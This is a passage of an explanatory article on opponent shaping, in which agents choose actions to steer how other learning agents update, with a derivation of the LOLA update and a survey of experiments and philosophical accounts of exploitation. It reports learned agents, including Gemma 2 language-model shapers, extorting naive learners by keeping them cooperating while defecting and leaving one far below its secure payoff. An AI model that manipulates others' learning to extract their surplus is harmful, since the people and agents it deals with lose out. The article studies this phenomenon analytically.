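# When Shaping Another Agent's Learning Builds Cooperation and When It Extracts Surplus

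## Agents that influence how other agents learn

Opponent shaping means choosing actions partly for their effect on what another agent will learn. The term comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error while interacting. Computer scientists who study auctions have examined the same practice from the seller's side, mostly without using the name. The "opponent" need not be an adversary, and much of the research concerns pairs of agents that could gain a great deal by cooperating.

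A *learner* is an agent that changes its behaviour in response to its past payoffs, such as bidding software that raises its bids after a run of profitable wins. A *shaper*, which auction theorists call the optimizer, is an agent that chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the learner will learn. A *naive learner* treats the other agent as a fixed part of its environment and looks for the behaviour that earns the highest payoff against it. A *learning-aware agent* is a shaper by design because its training takes into account that others are learning.

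The shaper and the learner usually play a repeated game, meaning the same game many times with each other. After every twenty rounds, say, the learner revises its policy, the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has seen. A naive learner revises toward whatever would have given it the highest payoff against the shaper's recent play. The shaper maximises its payoff over the whole series, taking the learner's revisions into account, so it will accept low payoffs for twenty rounds if they lead the learner to a policy that gives the shaper higher payoffs later.

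### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from the analysis in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
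|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating: 2 instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore the *best response* (the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other is doing) whatever the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another, so no player gains by changing alone. When the players meet only once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and each player earns 0 instead of the 1 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

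When players meet repeatedly, each can make its next move depend on the other's last one. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous through his work on the evolution of cooperation.

Defecting once against tit-for-tat gains a player 1 in the current round. To restore cooperation, the player must then cooperate through one round of retaliation, which yields −1 instead of 1. That loss counts as 2γ, where γ is the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's, so the defection is unprofitable whenever γ is above one half. With γ at 0.96, a value common in this research, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns a discounted average of 1 per round. Alternating between defection and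 cooperation earns about 0.53, and permanent defection earns 0.08, because it yields 2 in the first round and 0 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat, and two tit-for-tat players form a Nash equilibrium.

Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because cooperating with someone who defects no matter what only lowers a player's payoff by 1 each time. Results known as folk theorems show that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, some much worse for everyone than others. The concept of equilibrium alone gives no reason to expect players to reach the good ones.

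### Why two naive learners end up defecting

Suppose a player's counterpart cooperates with probability p after the player cooperates and with probability q after the player defects. In the table, cooperating lowers the player's immediate payoff by 1. It also raises the chance that the counterpart cooperates in the next round by p − q, and the player gets 2 more when the counterpart cooperates than when it defects (1 rather than −1, or 2 rather than 0). Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only when 2γ(p − q) is greater than 1. At γ = 0.96, the counterpart has to be about 52 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

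Tit-for-tat easily exceeds that threshold, with a gap of 100 points. A policy with random starting values usually doesn't, because its moves don't yet depend on the other player's. A naive learner facing such a policy gets a higher payoff by defecting, so it learns to defect, and the other player learns to defect for the same reason. Two players who choose by coin toss earn 0.5 each on average. From there, each update improves a learner's payoff against the other's current policy, but as both players update, their payoffs fall toward 0.

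A learner could give its counterpart a reason to cooperate by making its own actions depend on what the counterpart does. This increases the learner's reward because the counterpart learns from it, and it brings little or no gain if the counterpart's policy stays fixed. A naive learner's updates ignore the counterpart's learning. Once both learners have settled on defection, neither can do better by changing first.

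Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed this in about the simplest setting available. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents could compute exactly how a small change in those probabilities would alter their returns, so noise and poor exploration cannot explain the results. The naive learners came to defect in all five situations. The paper's payoffs are those in the table above minus 2. After adding the 2 back, each naive learner averaged 0.01 per round.

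### Two literatures

Foerster and colleagues wanted learning agents to cooperate. They expected such agents to take part in human society in settings such as traffic, where interests only partly coincide, and thought the consequences would be disastrous if the agents could not develop reciprocity. Earlier researchers had built reciprocity in by hand, in one case by training a cooperative policy and a defecting policy separately and then writing a rule for switching between them. Foerster and colleagues instead changed the learning rule. Under their method, LOLA, each agent anticipates the other's next update and accounts for its own influence on that update. In most runs, two LOLA agents learned something like tit-for-tat, and they earned 0.96 each.

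Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, that the agents surprised researchers by learning tit-for-tat without being told about it. A successor method from 2022, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which needs no explicit model of the other agent, produced a second surprise. M-FOS agents learned extortion strategies, which make cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains for the extortioner. William Press and Freeman Dyson had described such strategies only in 2012, and Dharna and colleagues remark that if the timing had been slightly different, AI agents might have discovered them first.

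The other literature began in November 2017, two months after OpenAI published the LOLA paper, with *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). The paper considers a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer, whose valuation of the item varies from round to round. Previous work had assumed a buyer who reasons perfectly about how each bid will affect later prices. Braverman's buyer instead chooses bids with a standard learning algorithm that, in the long run, does about as well as the best fixed way of bidding would have done. There was some evidence for this assumption, since an earlier study had found that advertisers' bidding on the search engine Bing was largely consistent with this kind of learning.

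Braverman and colleagues showed that when a buyer uses one of a common class of learning algorithms to choose bids, a seller can earn revenue arbitrarily close to the full value the buyer places on the items. The seller gives items away early, which teaches the buyer to bid high, and charges very high prices near the end. Braverman and colleagues also constructed a different learning algorithm against which the seller can do no better than post the best single price in every round, so a buyer can avoid this loss by learning differently.

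In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) extended the question from auctions to general two-player games. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the optimizer can always secure nearly as much as it would get by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner respond to it. In some games, against some learners, the optimizer can secure strictly more. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) then extended the seller's near-total extraction from one buyer to several.

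The two groups measured success differently, which affects how their results read. Researchers in the first tradition reported average payoffs and counted it a success when both players' payoffs rose. In the second, the theorems concern the seller's revenue or the optimizer's utility, and the learner's welfare appears mostly as surplus to extract. Yet a LOLA agent and Braverman's seller both choose their current actions with the other agent's future policy in mind.

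### One method, opposite results

The same method yields reciprocity between some agents and exploitation between others. Meulemans and colleagues produced both with a single objective. They first trained learning-aware agents against naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the agents developed extortion policies even when they started as pure defectors. The researchers then trained two of these extortioners against each other, and their policies became cooperative. Each agent now faced a different counterpart but was still maximising only its own payoff.

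Learning awareness does not guarantee cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a group of only learning-aware agents, the group did not escape mutual defection. Agents in a group that also included naive learners learned to cooperate.

Exploitation does not always leave the exploited party worse off. When Foerster and colleagues paired one LOLA agent with one naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 per round and the naive learner earned 0.46. The naive learner would have earned only 0.01 with another naive learner.

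Shaping can therefore help both parties (equally or unequally), help one and harm the other, or harm both. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) gives recent examples with language models. Copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, played simple games by answering with one letter per round. In the control condition, two naive learners played each other. In the other condition, a shaper replaced one of them. The learner updated after every twenty-round game and the shaper only after every five games, which let the shaper act on the learner's changes. The table shows these results beside those for LOLA. In each pair in the last column, the shaper's payoff comes first.

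| Outcome | Game and players | Without the shaper | With the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain equally | Stag hunt, language models (Garcia Segura and colleagues) | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Both gain unequally | Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agent and naive learner (Foerster and colleagues) | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.72, 0.46 |
| One gains at the other's cost | Prisoner's dilemma, language models (Garcia Segura and colleagues) | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
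| Both lose | Prisoner's dilemma, second-order LOLA agent and LOLA agent (Foerster and colleagues) | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.83, 0.86 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters who go for the stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes for it alone gets nothing, and two who hunt hares get 1 each. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares. The shaper and the learner were both better off hunting the stag together, so the shaper only had to steer them to that outcome.

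The language models played a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs from the ones above: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. A payoff of 3.96 means that the shaper defected nearly all the time while its partner nearly always cooperated. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally let it fall gradually toward zero. The learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so it had not found a best response, and the shaper's profit depended on that failure. The experiment used one small model and five random seeds, so it is unclear how far the result carries over to larger models or to learners that update faster.

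A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its counterpart is a LOLA agent and tries to shape it on that basis. The control in the last row is a pair of ordinary LOLA agents, and both players did worse than in that control. Compared with two naive learners, who got 0.01 each, the same result would be a large gain for both players.

In the game of chicken, whether a shaper seems to extract surplus can depend on the baseline. Two drivers head for each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, they get 3 and 1 respectively. Both get 2 if both swerve, and each loses 5 if they crash. In the experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues, pairs of naive learners averaged 2.00 each, but when a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper averaged 2.98 and the learner 1.01. The learner's average was about half what it was in naive pairs, but no naive pair settled on 2 each. Every naive run ended with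 one driver swerving and the other going straight, so the 2.00 average combines runs in which a learner got 3 with runs in which it got 1. Compared with the runs in which it would have swerved anyway, the learner lost nothing.

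## Baselines and measures for judging who gained

Anyone who says that a shaper exploited a learner is comparing the actual outcome with another one, the *baseline*, even if they don't name it. In the chicken experiment, the learner lost either half its payoff or nothing, depending on the baseline.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the learner always cooperates and the shaper defects in a share q of the rounds. Extortion can keep a learner in this pattern. The shaper gets 2 when it defects and 1 when it cooperates, an average of 1 + q. The learner gets −1 when the shaper defects and 1 when it cooperates, an average of 1 − 2q. Each extra defection gives the shaper 1 more and the learner 2 less, so the joint payoff, 2 − q, falls as the shaper defects more.

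| Outcome | Shaper | Learner | Joint payoff | Shaper's share of the surplus | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | no surplus | 0 |
| q = 0 (mutual cooperation) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| q = 2/7 | 9/7 | 3/7 | 12/7 | 75% | 27/49 (about 0.55) |
| q = 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 100% | 0 |

The last two columns take mutual defection as the baseline.

### What each measure picks up

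The joint payoff measures how much the pair produced but not how it was divided. If the shaper defected in every round, it would get 2 per round and the learner would get −1. The joint payoff would then be 1, which is higher than the 0 of mutual defection, even though the learner would be worse off.

A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off than at the baseline and none worse off. The pair (9/7, 3/7) is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection but not on mutual cooperation, where the learner gets 1 instead of 3/7. The test is easy to pass when the baseline is mutual defection, because every q from 0 to 1/2 passes, including the end point at which the learner gets nothing.

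The *surplus* is the joint payoff above the baseline. With a joint baseline of 0, the surplus at q = 2/7 is 12/7, of which the shaper gets 9/7, or 75%. With mutual cooperation as the baseline, there is no surplus, because the joint payoff has fallen from 2 to 12/7. The same outcome can therefore be accurately described as the shaper taking three quarters of the gains or as the shaper destroying value, depending on the baseline.

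The *Nash product* multiplies the two players' gains over the status quo, which is what each would get without an agreement. John Nash argued in 1950 that rational bargainers would settle on the outcome that makes this product largest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a seller will take no less than $100 for her phone and a buyer will pay no more than $200. A price of $150 gives each a gain of 50 and a product of 2,500, while a price of $120 gives gains of 80 and 20 and a product of 1,600. If one of them cared more about the first dollars than the later ones, the product would be largest at an uneven split. In the table, the product is (1 + q)(1 − 2q), which is highest at q = 0, where the outcome is (1, 1).

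Nash's product has a practical advantage for trained agents, whose designers set the scale of their rewards more or less arbitrarily. Multiplying the learner's payoffs by ten makes every Nash product ten times larger and leaves their ranking unchanged. But it cuts the shaper's share at q = 2/7 from 75% to 23%, though neither agent acts differently. Sums and shares are meaningful only if a point is worth the same to both sides.

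A flawed baseline distorts all of these measures except the joint payoff. In a variation on the encyclopedia's example, the seller needs cash at once because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. With more time she might get as much as $1,000, but her desperation lowers the price she will accept, and the Nash price falls with it. Similarly, a shaper in a repeated game can bring about mutual defection by defecting until the learner stops cooperating. Almost any terms it offers afterwards will be a Pareto improvement on mutual defection.

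### The candidate baselines

Six baselines recur in the literature. The table gives five for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, with the shaper's payoff first. The sixth is what this particular learner would have earned without shaping, which depends on who would have taken the shaper's place.

| Baseline | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Security levels | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Two naive learners | 0.01, 0.01 | 2.00, 2.00 on average |
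| Nash equilibrium of a single round | 0, 0 | 3, 1 or 1, 3 (or about 1.86 each if both randomise) |
| Stackelberg outcome with the shaper leading | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Fair bargain | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's **security level** is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Always defecting guarantees 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, and always swerving guarantees 1 in chicken. Security level is the lowest baseline, so falling below it is the most serious finding. The language model that earned 0.10 against a shaper fell well below its security level of 1.

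**Two naive learners** are the usual control condition in opponent-shaping experiments, used to measure what shaping changed. The result depends on the point in training chosen for comparison, because the payoffs of naive learners that start by choosing actions at random with equal probability fall from 0.5 each to about 0. A learner held to a payoff of 3/7, about 0.43, is slightly worse off than at the start of training but much better off than it would have been after training with another naive learner.

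**Nash equilibrium.** This baseline is clear for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but it is nearly useless for the repeated game unless someone specifies which equilibrium. By the folk theorems, if the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they can jointly produce that give each more than its security level are equilibrium payoffs. The pair (9/7, 3/7) qualifies, so an extorted learner may still be in equilibrium.

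The **Stackelberg value** is the best payoff a player can get by publicly committing to one mixed strategy (a fixed set of probabilities over its actions) when the other player best-responds to it. In chicken, a driver who commits to going straight gets 3 and leaves the other with 1. The language models averaged almost the same payoffs, 2.98 and 1.01, which suggests that shaping worked about as well there as a believable public commitment would have. Commitment gives no advantage over equilibrium play in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) notes that the Stackelberg value in these games equals the equilibrium payoff.

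Research on no-regret learners uses the Stackelberg value to judge whether a learner can be exploited. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a learner *manipulable* if a leader can keep earning a constant amount per round above the Stackelberg value. When the learner has private information, such as how much a buyer values the goods, the corresponding benchmark in *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) is the Myerson revenue, the most a seller could expect from any fixed way of selling.

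This benchmark measures only the shaper's payoff. At (9/7, 3/7) the shaper is far above its single-round Stackelberg value of 0, but the learner is also 3/7 better off than at the Stackelberg outcome. In chicken the shaper does not exceed the benchmark, even though the learner may have lost half its expected payoff. The benchmark also depends on what the shaper can commit to. If it can announce a policy for the whole repeated game, it can promise to defect in just under half the rounds as long as the learner cooperates, and in every round once the learner stops. A patient learner's best response is to keep cooperating, which earns it slightly more than 0. The shaper's value is then close to 1.5, as shown in the last row of the first table.

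The obvious **fair bargain** in both games is symmetric, (1, 1) or (2, 2). *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) argues for a more general version, the egalitarian bargaining solution, which balances the players' gains and guarantees each at least its security level. The paper presents a situation in which neither the single-round equilibrium nor the sum of rewards is an appropriate target for agents playing a repeated game.

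**The learner's own unshaped payoff** is one baseline. In the laboratory, it is often the learner's payoff when two naive learners play each other. Outside the laboratory, the learner might otherwise face a quite different kind of agent. For instance, Braverman's buyer would probably face a seller who posts the best single price every day, and it would keep the difference whenever its valuation exceeded that price. Against the shaping seller, it keeps almost nothing.

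Published comparisons don't always include this baseline. Meulemans and colleagues also tested their agents in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game in which players earn rewards by picking apples, which grow faster if somebody cleans a river. Players can also "zap" each other to freeze them for a while. The shapers got the naive learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping, but the learners still earned more than naive learners matched with agents trained by rival methods. This is good evidence that learners do better when shaped by this method than by its rivals, but it doesn't establish how they would have done with an ordinary naive partner.

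### Splitting a game into common interest and conflict

We can separate the value a shaper creates from the value it transfers by splitting the game in two. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) write any two-player game as the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. If the players' payoffs are A and B, both receive the average, (A + B)/2, in the common-interest game. In the zero-sum game, the first player receives (A − B)/2 and the second receives (B − A)/2. The prisoner's dilemma splits as follows.

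| Moves | Original payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Only the shaper defects | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Only the learner defects | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The temptation to defect comes entirely from the last column. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the common part falls by half a point for each player, and one and a half points move from the cooperator to the defector.

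The same arithmetic applies to average payoffs. The pair (9/7, 3/7) consists of a common part of 6/7 each and a transfer of 3/7 from learner to shaper. The common part is 1/7 lower than under mutual cooperation, so after the transfer the shaper is 2/7 ahead and the learner 4/7 behind. In the language-model stag hunt, both players gained equally, so the whole change was in the common part. In chicken, shaping left the common part at about 2 and moved nearly a full point from one player to the other.

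Kalai and Kalai use the split to define what a fair arbitrator should award, the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Each player gets the highest payoff available in the common-interest part plus the payoff it can guarantee in the zero-sum part, which can be negative. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best common payoff is 1, and the zero-sum part is worth 0 to both players because both would defect in it. The coco value is therefore (1, 1), which the Nash product also selects.

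Their own example is less symmetric. Two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. Sellers who pick the same place split its customers. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. If each looks after itself, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. Their combined profit is highest, at $240, when the first seller takes the airport and the second takes the beach, but the first then earns only $40. The common-interest part is worth $120 to each. In the zero-sum part, where each tries to outdo the other, the second seller gains $25 and the first loses $25. The coco value therefore divides the $240 fairly but unequally, with $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second, so the second has to pay the first $55. Each ends up $45 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

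The coco value requires a common currency that players can transfer one for one, as the sellers can with dollars. A shaper in the prisoner's dilemma has no such currency and can only extract value by defecting, which takes 2 points from the learner for every 1 the shaper gains. The coco value also covers only two players, because the zero-sum half of the theory does not extend to three. It gives no credit for commitment either, since one of Kalai and Kalai's six axioms is that taking an option away from a player can never raise that player's value. In chicken, a driver who can no longer swerve does better than one who can, but the coco value stays at 2 each. Anyone who uses it as the baseline is deciding that the driver is not fairly entitled to the extra point won by commitment.

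### Why low regret does not mean a good payoff

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) defines regret as the worst-case gap between what an algorithm earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. Regret is a questionable measure of how well a learner has done against a player who responds to its moves, because the comparison holds that player's moves fixed.

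In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best fixed action in hindsight, and each round of cooperation earns 1 less than defecting would have. A player's average regret therefore equals the share of rounds in which it cooperated. Two players who always defect have no regret and each earn 0 per round, while two who always cooperate have the largest possible regret, 1 per round, and each earn 1. The always-cooperating learner in the first table has a regret of 1 at every q, whether it earns 1 or nothing. A learner that keeps its regret low relative to the best fixed action can neither be extorted in this game nor sustain cooperation.

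Chicken has the opposite problem, because players with low regret can earn very different payoffs. If one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight, neither has any regret, but the first earns 1 and the second earns 3. Brown and colleagues show that, in general, a pair of regret guarantees determines only a range of average payoffs, and that for every point in that range, some algorithms with those guarantees reach it. They also find that a stronger guarantee can lead to a lower reward. A learner has no *swap regret* if it would not have gained by replacing any one action with another every time it played it. In almost every game without an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, at least one of two such learners would earn significantly more by switching from its learning algorithm to its Stackelberg strategy.

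One can repair regret as a measure by counting how the other player would have reacted to each alternative. Always cooperating with tit-for-tat then leaves no regret, because tit-for-tat would have answered permanent defection with permanent defection. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) defines a form of regret for opponents that adapt, and proves conditions under which players who both keep it low converge to an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The result doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, and permanent mutual defection is one of them.

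### Exploitation without harm

So far "exploited" has meant only that a learner did worse than some baseline. In moral use, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, which is why we don't condemn a chess player for exploiting a gap in the opponent's defence. Philosophers distinguish harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than they were before and than they were entitled to be, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but on unfair terms.

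The standard example is a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that both parties are better off than if they had never met. But the hiker is much worse off than if she had paid a fair price. On this account the seller gains at her expense, because he keeps part of a surplus that should have gone to her. Like the hiker, the learner at 3/7 is worse off than under fair terms, though better off than under mutual defection.

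Fair terms are hard to define. An equal split of the surplus is a poor test in the hiker's case. If she values her life at $1 million, the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million and she gets 99.9% of it, so the test implies that she is exploiting the seller. A shaper's 75% share is therefore weak evidence of exploitation on its own. It is stronger evidence in the prisoner's dilemma than in the desert, because the two players in the dilemma have the same options and the same things to offer each other.

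Wertheimer's alternative is the price the goods would fetch in a competitive market without undue pressure or gaps in information. In the seventeenth century, John Locke similarly held that if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one. This standard is hard to apply to two agents locked into a repeated game, because they have no market price.

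An older test from economics is easier to carry over. Joan Robinson wrote in 1933 that a factor of production is exploited if its price is below its marginal net productivity, roughly what it adds to the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, each act of cooperation takes 1 from the cooperator and gives the other player 2, so it adds 1 to the joint payoff. At q = 2/7, the learner adds 1 per round and receives 3/7, while the shaper adds 5/7 and receives 9/7. By this test, the learner receives 4/7 too little and the shaper 4/7 too much.

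John Roemer's theory of exploitation uses an explicit baseline, which is what a group would get if it withdrew with some specified set of assets. The group is exploited if it would do better by withdrawing and the group left behind would do worse, provided that one group dominates the other. People who disagree about whether a group is exploited may therefore only disagree about which assets it should be allowed to take. A payoff of 3/7 looks acceptable if the learner's alternative is to withdraw into permanent defection, which gives it 0. If the learner has a claim to a partner who reciprocates, its alternative is 1, and it looks exploited at 3/7.

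Some philosophers doubt that a deal that benefits both sides can be seriously wrong. They defend the non-worseness claim, which holds that if someone has a right not to deal with you, a consensual deal that benefits you both and harms nobody else can't be morally worse than no deal. In its favor, it seems odd to blame someone who sells generators at inflated prices after a disaster more than someone who stays home and sells nothing. Most theorists of exploitation still reject the claim. Even those who accept it need not excuse the seller, since they could conclude that staying home is worse than people assume.

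The non-worseness claim fits shaping badly in any case, because it assumes that both parties consent and that they could choose not to interact. A naive learner doesn't account for being shaped, so it is hard to see in what sense it consented. Many shapers also cannot avoid interacting. When two cars meet at a junction, they will interact regardless, so the alternative to extorting the other driver is to drive differently.

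The shaper's state of mind may also matter. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, describes exploitation as using a person by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and denies that it is unjust by definition. Benjamin Ferguson adds the condition that the exploiter believes, or ought to believe, that its gains wrong the other party. Without this condition, he argues, nearly every transaction would count as exploitation, since so few are perfectly fair. A program that learned extortion by following its reward may hold no such belief. On Ferguson's view, it would then be more plausible to accuse the people who trained or deployed the program, if they ought to have known that its gains wronged the other party.

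It may be wrong for outsiders to prohibit a deal even when the deal itself is wrong. Wood warned that stopping an exploitative deal can leave the vulnerable party worse off, since they lose the deal and remain vulnerable. The argument for intervening is strongest when the stronger party is a monopolist who would rather trade at a reasonable price than not trade at all. The shaper in the table fits that description, because it earns 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. A rule that only kept the learner from falling below its mutual defection payoff would still let the shaper defect in half the rounds.

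## How an agent takes another's learning into account

LOLA turns a naive learner into a shaper by adding one term to its learning rule.

### Deriving the LOLA update

Let x be the shaper's policy and y the learner's, each written as a list of adjustable numbers. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each list could hold the five probabilities of cooperating. Let V₁(x, y) and V₂(x, y) be the expected payoffs to the shaper and the learner when they play these policies.

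The learner is naive, so it moves y a small distance in the direction that raises V₂ fastest:

Δy = η · ∂V₂/∂y

Here η is the learner's step size. The shaper chooses x to maximise its payoff after that step, V₁(x, y + Δy), instead of its payoff now. When the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(x, y + Δy) ≈ V₁(x, y) + Δy · ∂V₁/∂y

The shaper can change only x. Substituting the learner's step for Δy and differentiating with respect to x gives the direction in which Foerster and colleagues move the shaper's policy:

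∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)

The first part is the ordinary gradient, which a naive learner would also follow. The rest is the shaping term, which multiplies how much the shaper gains from a change in the learner's policy (∂V₁/∂y) by how much the shaper can alter the learner's incentive to make that change (∂²V₂/∂x∂y). The term is zero if the learner's policy doesn't affect the shaper's return or if the shaper can't alter the learner's incentive.

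The full derivative has another term, because ∂V₁/∂y also depends on x. This term would adapt the shaper's policy to the update the learner was already going to make. Foerster and colleagues dropped it to focus on steering the learner, and left its effect for later work.

A stripped-down prisoner's dilemma shows the term at work. Suppose the learner cooperates with the same probability y in every round, while the shaper cooperates with probability p after the learner has cooperated and q after it has defected. In the payoff table, a player gets 2 whenever the other cooperates and gives up 1 whenever it cooperates itself. Ignoring the first round and discounting, the shaper cooperates in a share c = q + (p − q)y of rounds, so

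V₁ = 2y − c and V₂ = 2c − y

Suppose p, q and y all start at one half. The ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both p and q, because with y fixed, cooperating more only lowers the shaper's payoff. The learner's incentive to cooperate more is ∂V₂/∂y = 2(p − q) − 1, which rises by twice any increase in p and falls by twice any increase in q. The shaper gains 2 for each unit of y at this starting point, so the shaping term is +4η for p and −4η for q. The total gradient is 4η − 0.5 for p and −4η − 0.5 for q. If η is above 1/8, the shaper starts to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection, which is a move toward tit-for-tat. If the learner is slower, with η below 1/8, the shaper reduces both p and q.

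### The learner's welfare is absent

V₂ enters the update only through ∂²V₂/∂x∂y, which measures how the learner's incentive shifts. Adding 100 to each of the learner's payoffs would not change the update, and neither would any harm the shaper does to the learner regardless of how the learner behaves. In the example, V₂ includes 2q, which the learner gets whatever it does, but the shaping term still drives q down. The term pushes the shaper to reward the learner's cooperation because the shaper profits from it, and would equally push the shaper to reward behaviour that ruined the learner if the shaper profited from that.

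The same rule can therefore divide the gains differently. Suppose the learner already cooperates every time and q has fallen to 0. The ordinary gradient pulls p down at a rate of 1, while the shaping term pushes it up at a rate of 2η(2 − p). With η at 0.5, these forces balance at p = 1, and each player gets 1. With η at 0.4, they balance at p = 0.75, where the shaper gets 1.25 and the learner 0.5. The faster learner, with η at 0.5, gets an even split because the shaper expects more in return for each concession. These figures are only an illustration, because the formula ignores that the learner can't cooperate more than 100% of the time.

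### The first experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and on repeated matching pennies, with 50 training runs for each method. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

One version of each method used exact gradients, and the other estimated them from sampled play, with 4,000 parallel games per batch. Even in the sampled version, the LOLA agents could read each other's policy parameters. The table gives the results, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs converted to the scale used above.

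| Method | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat score | Prisoner's dilemma: payoff per round | Matching pennies: equilibrium score | Matching pennies: standard deviation of payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | 0.94 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | 0.02 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | 0.83 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The naive learners score about 20% for tit-for-tat even though, judging by their payoffs, they defected nearly all the time, so the lowest possible score seems to be well above zero. The payoffs are the clearer evidence. Sampling noise lowered the LOLA agents' payoffs by about a tenth of a point per round, but they still did far better than naive learners.

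Matching pennies is zero-sum, so the shaper loses whatever the learner gains by changing its policy. The derivation therefore predicts that the shaping term will push the shaper toward policies that leave the learner nothing to gain, such as randomising evenly. The naive learners drifted into nearly deterministic play, which their opponents could exploit, and their payoffs varied widely from run to run.

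Foerster and colleagues also ran LOLA and four older learning algorithms in a round-robin tournament on both games. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA earned the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. The ranking used only each algorithm's own earnings, so it doesn't show how LOLA's partners fared.

The coin game was the hardest test. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear one at a time. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Taking the other's coin is like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, except that it requires several moves. If both agents take every coin they can, each scores 0 on average. Neural networks with memory controlled the agents, so the gradients could not be computed exactly.

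Over ten training runs, naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour. When the LOLA agents had to estimate each other's parameters from observed moves instead of reading them directly, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from an agent that ignores colour.

### Shaping over a whole training run

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, criticized LOLA for looking only one learning step ahead and for needing access to the other agent's learning algorithm. They also pointed out that when two LOLA agents train together, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. In their version of chicken, where a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100, two LOLA agents averaged a payoff of about −86. Each drove straight to teach the other to swerve, and neither learned to swerve.

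Their method, M-FOS, treats the whole training run as one long game made up of ordinary games, which they call inner episodes:

1. The shaper and the learner start with new policies.
2. They play one inner episode, such as a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma.
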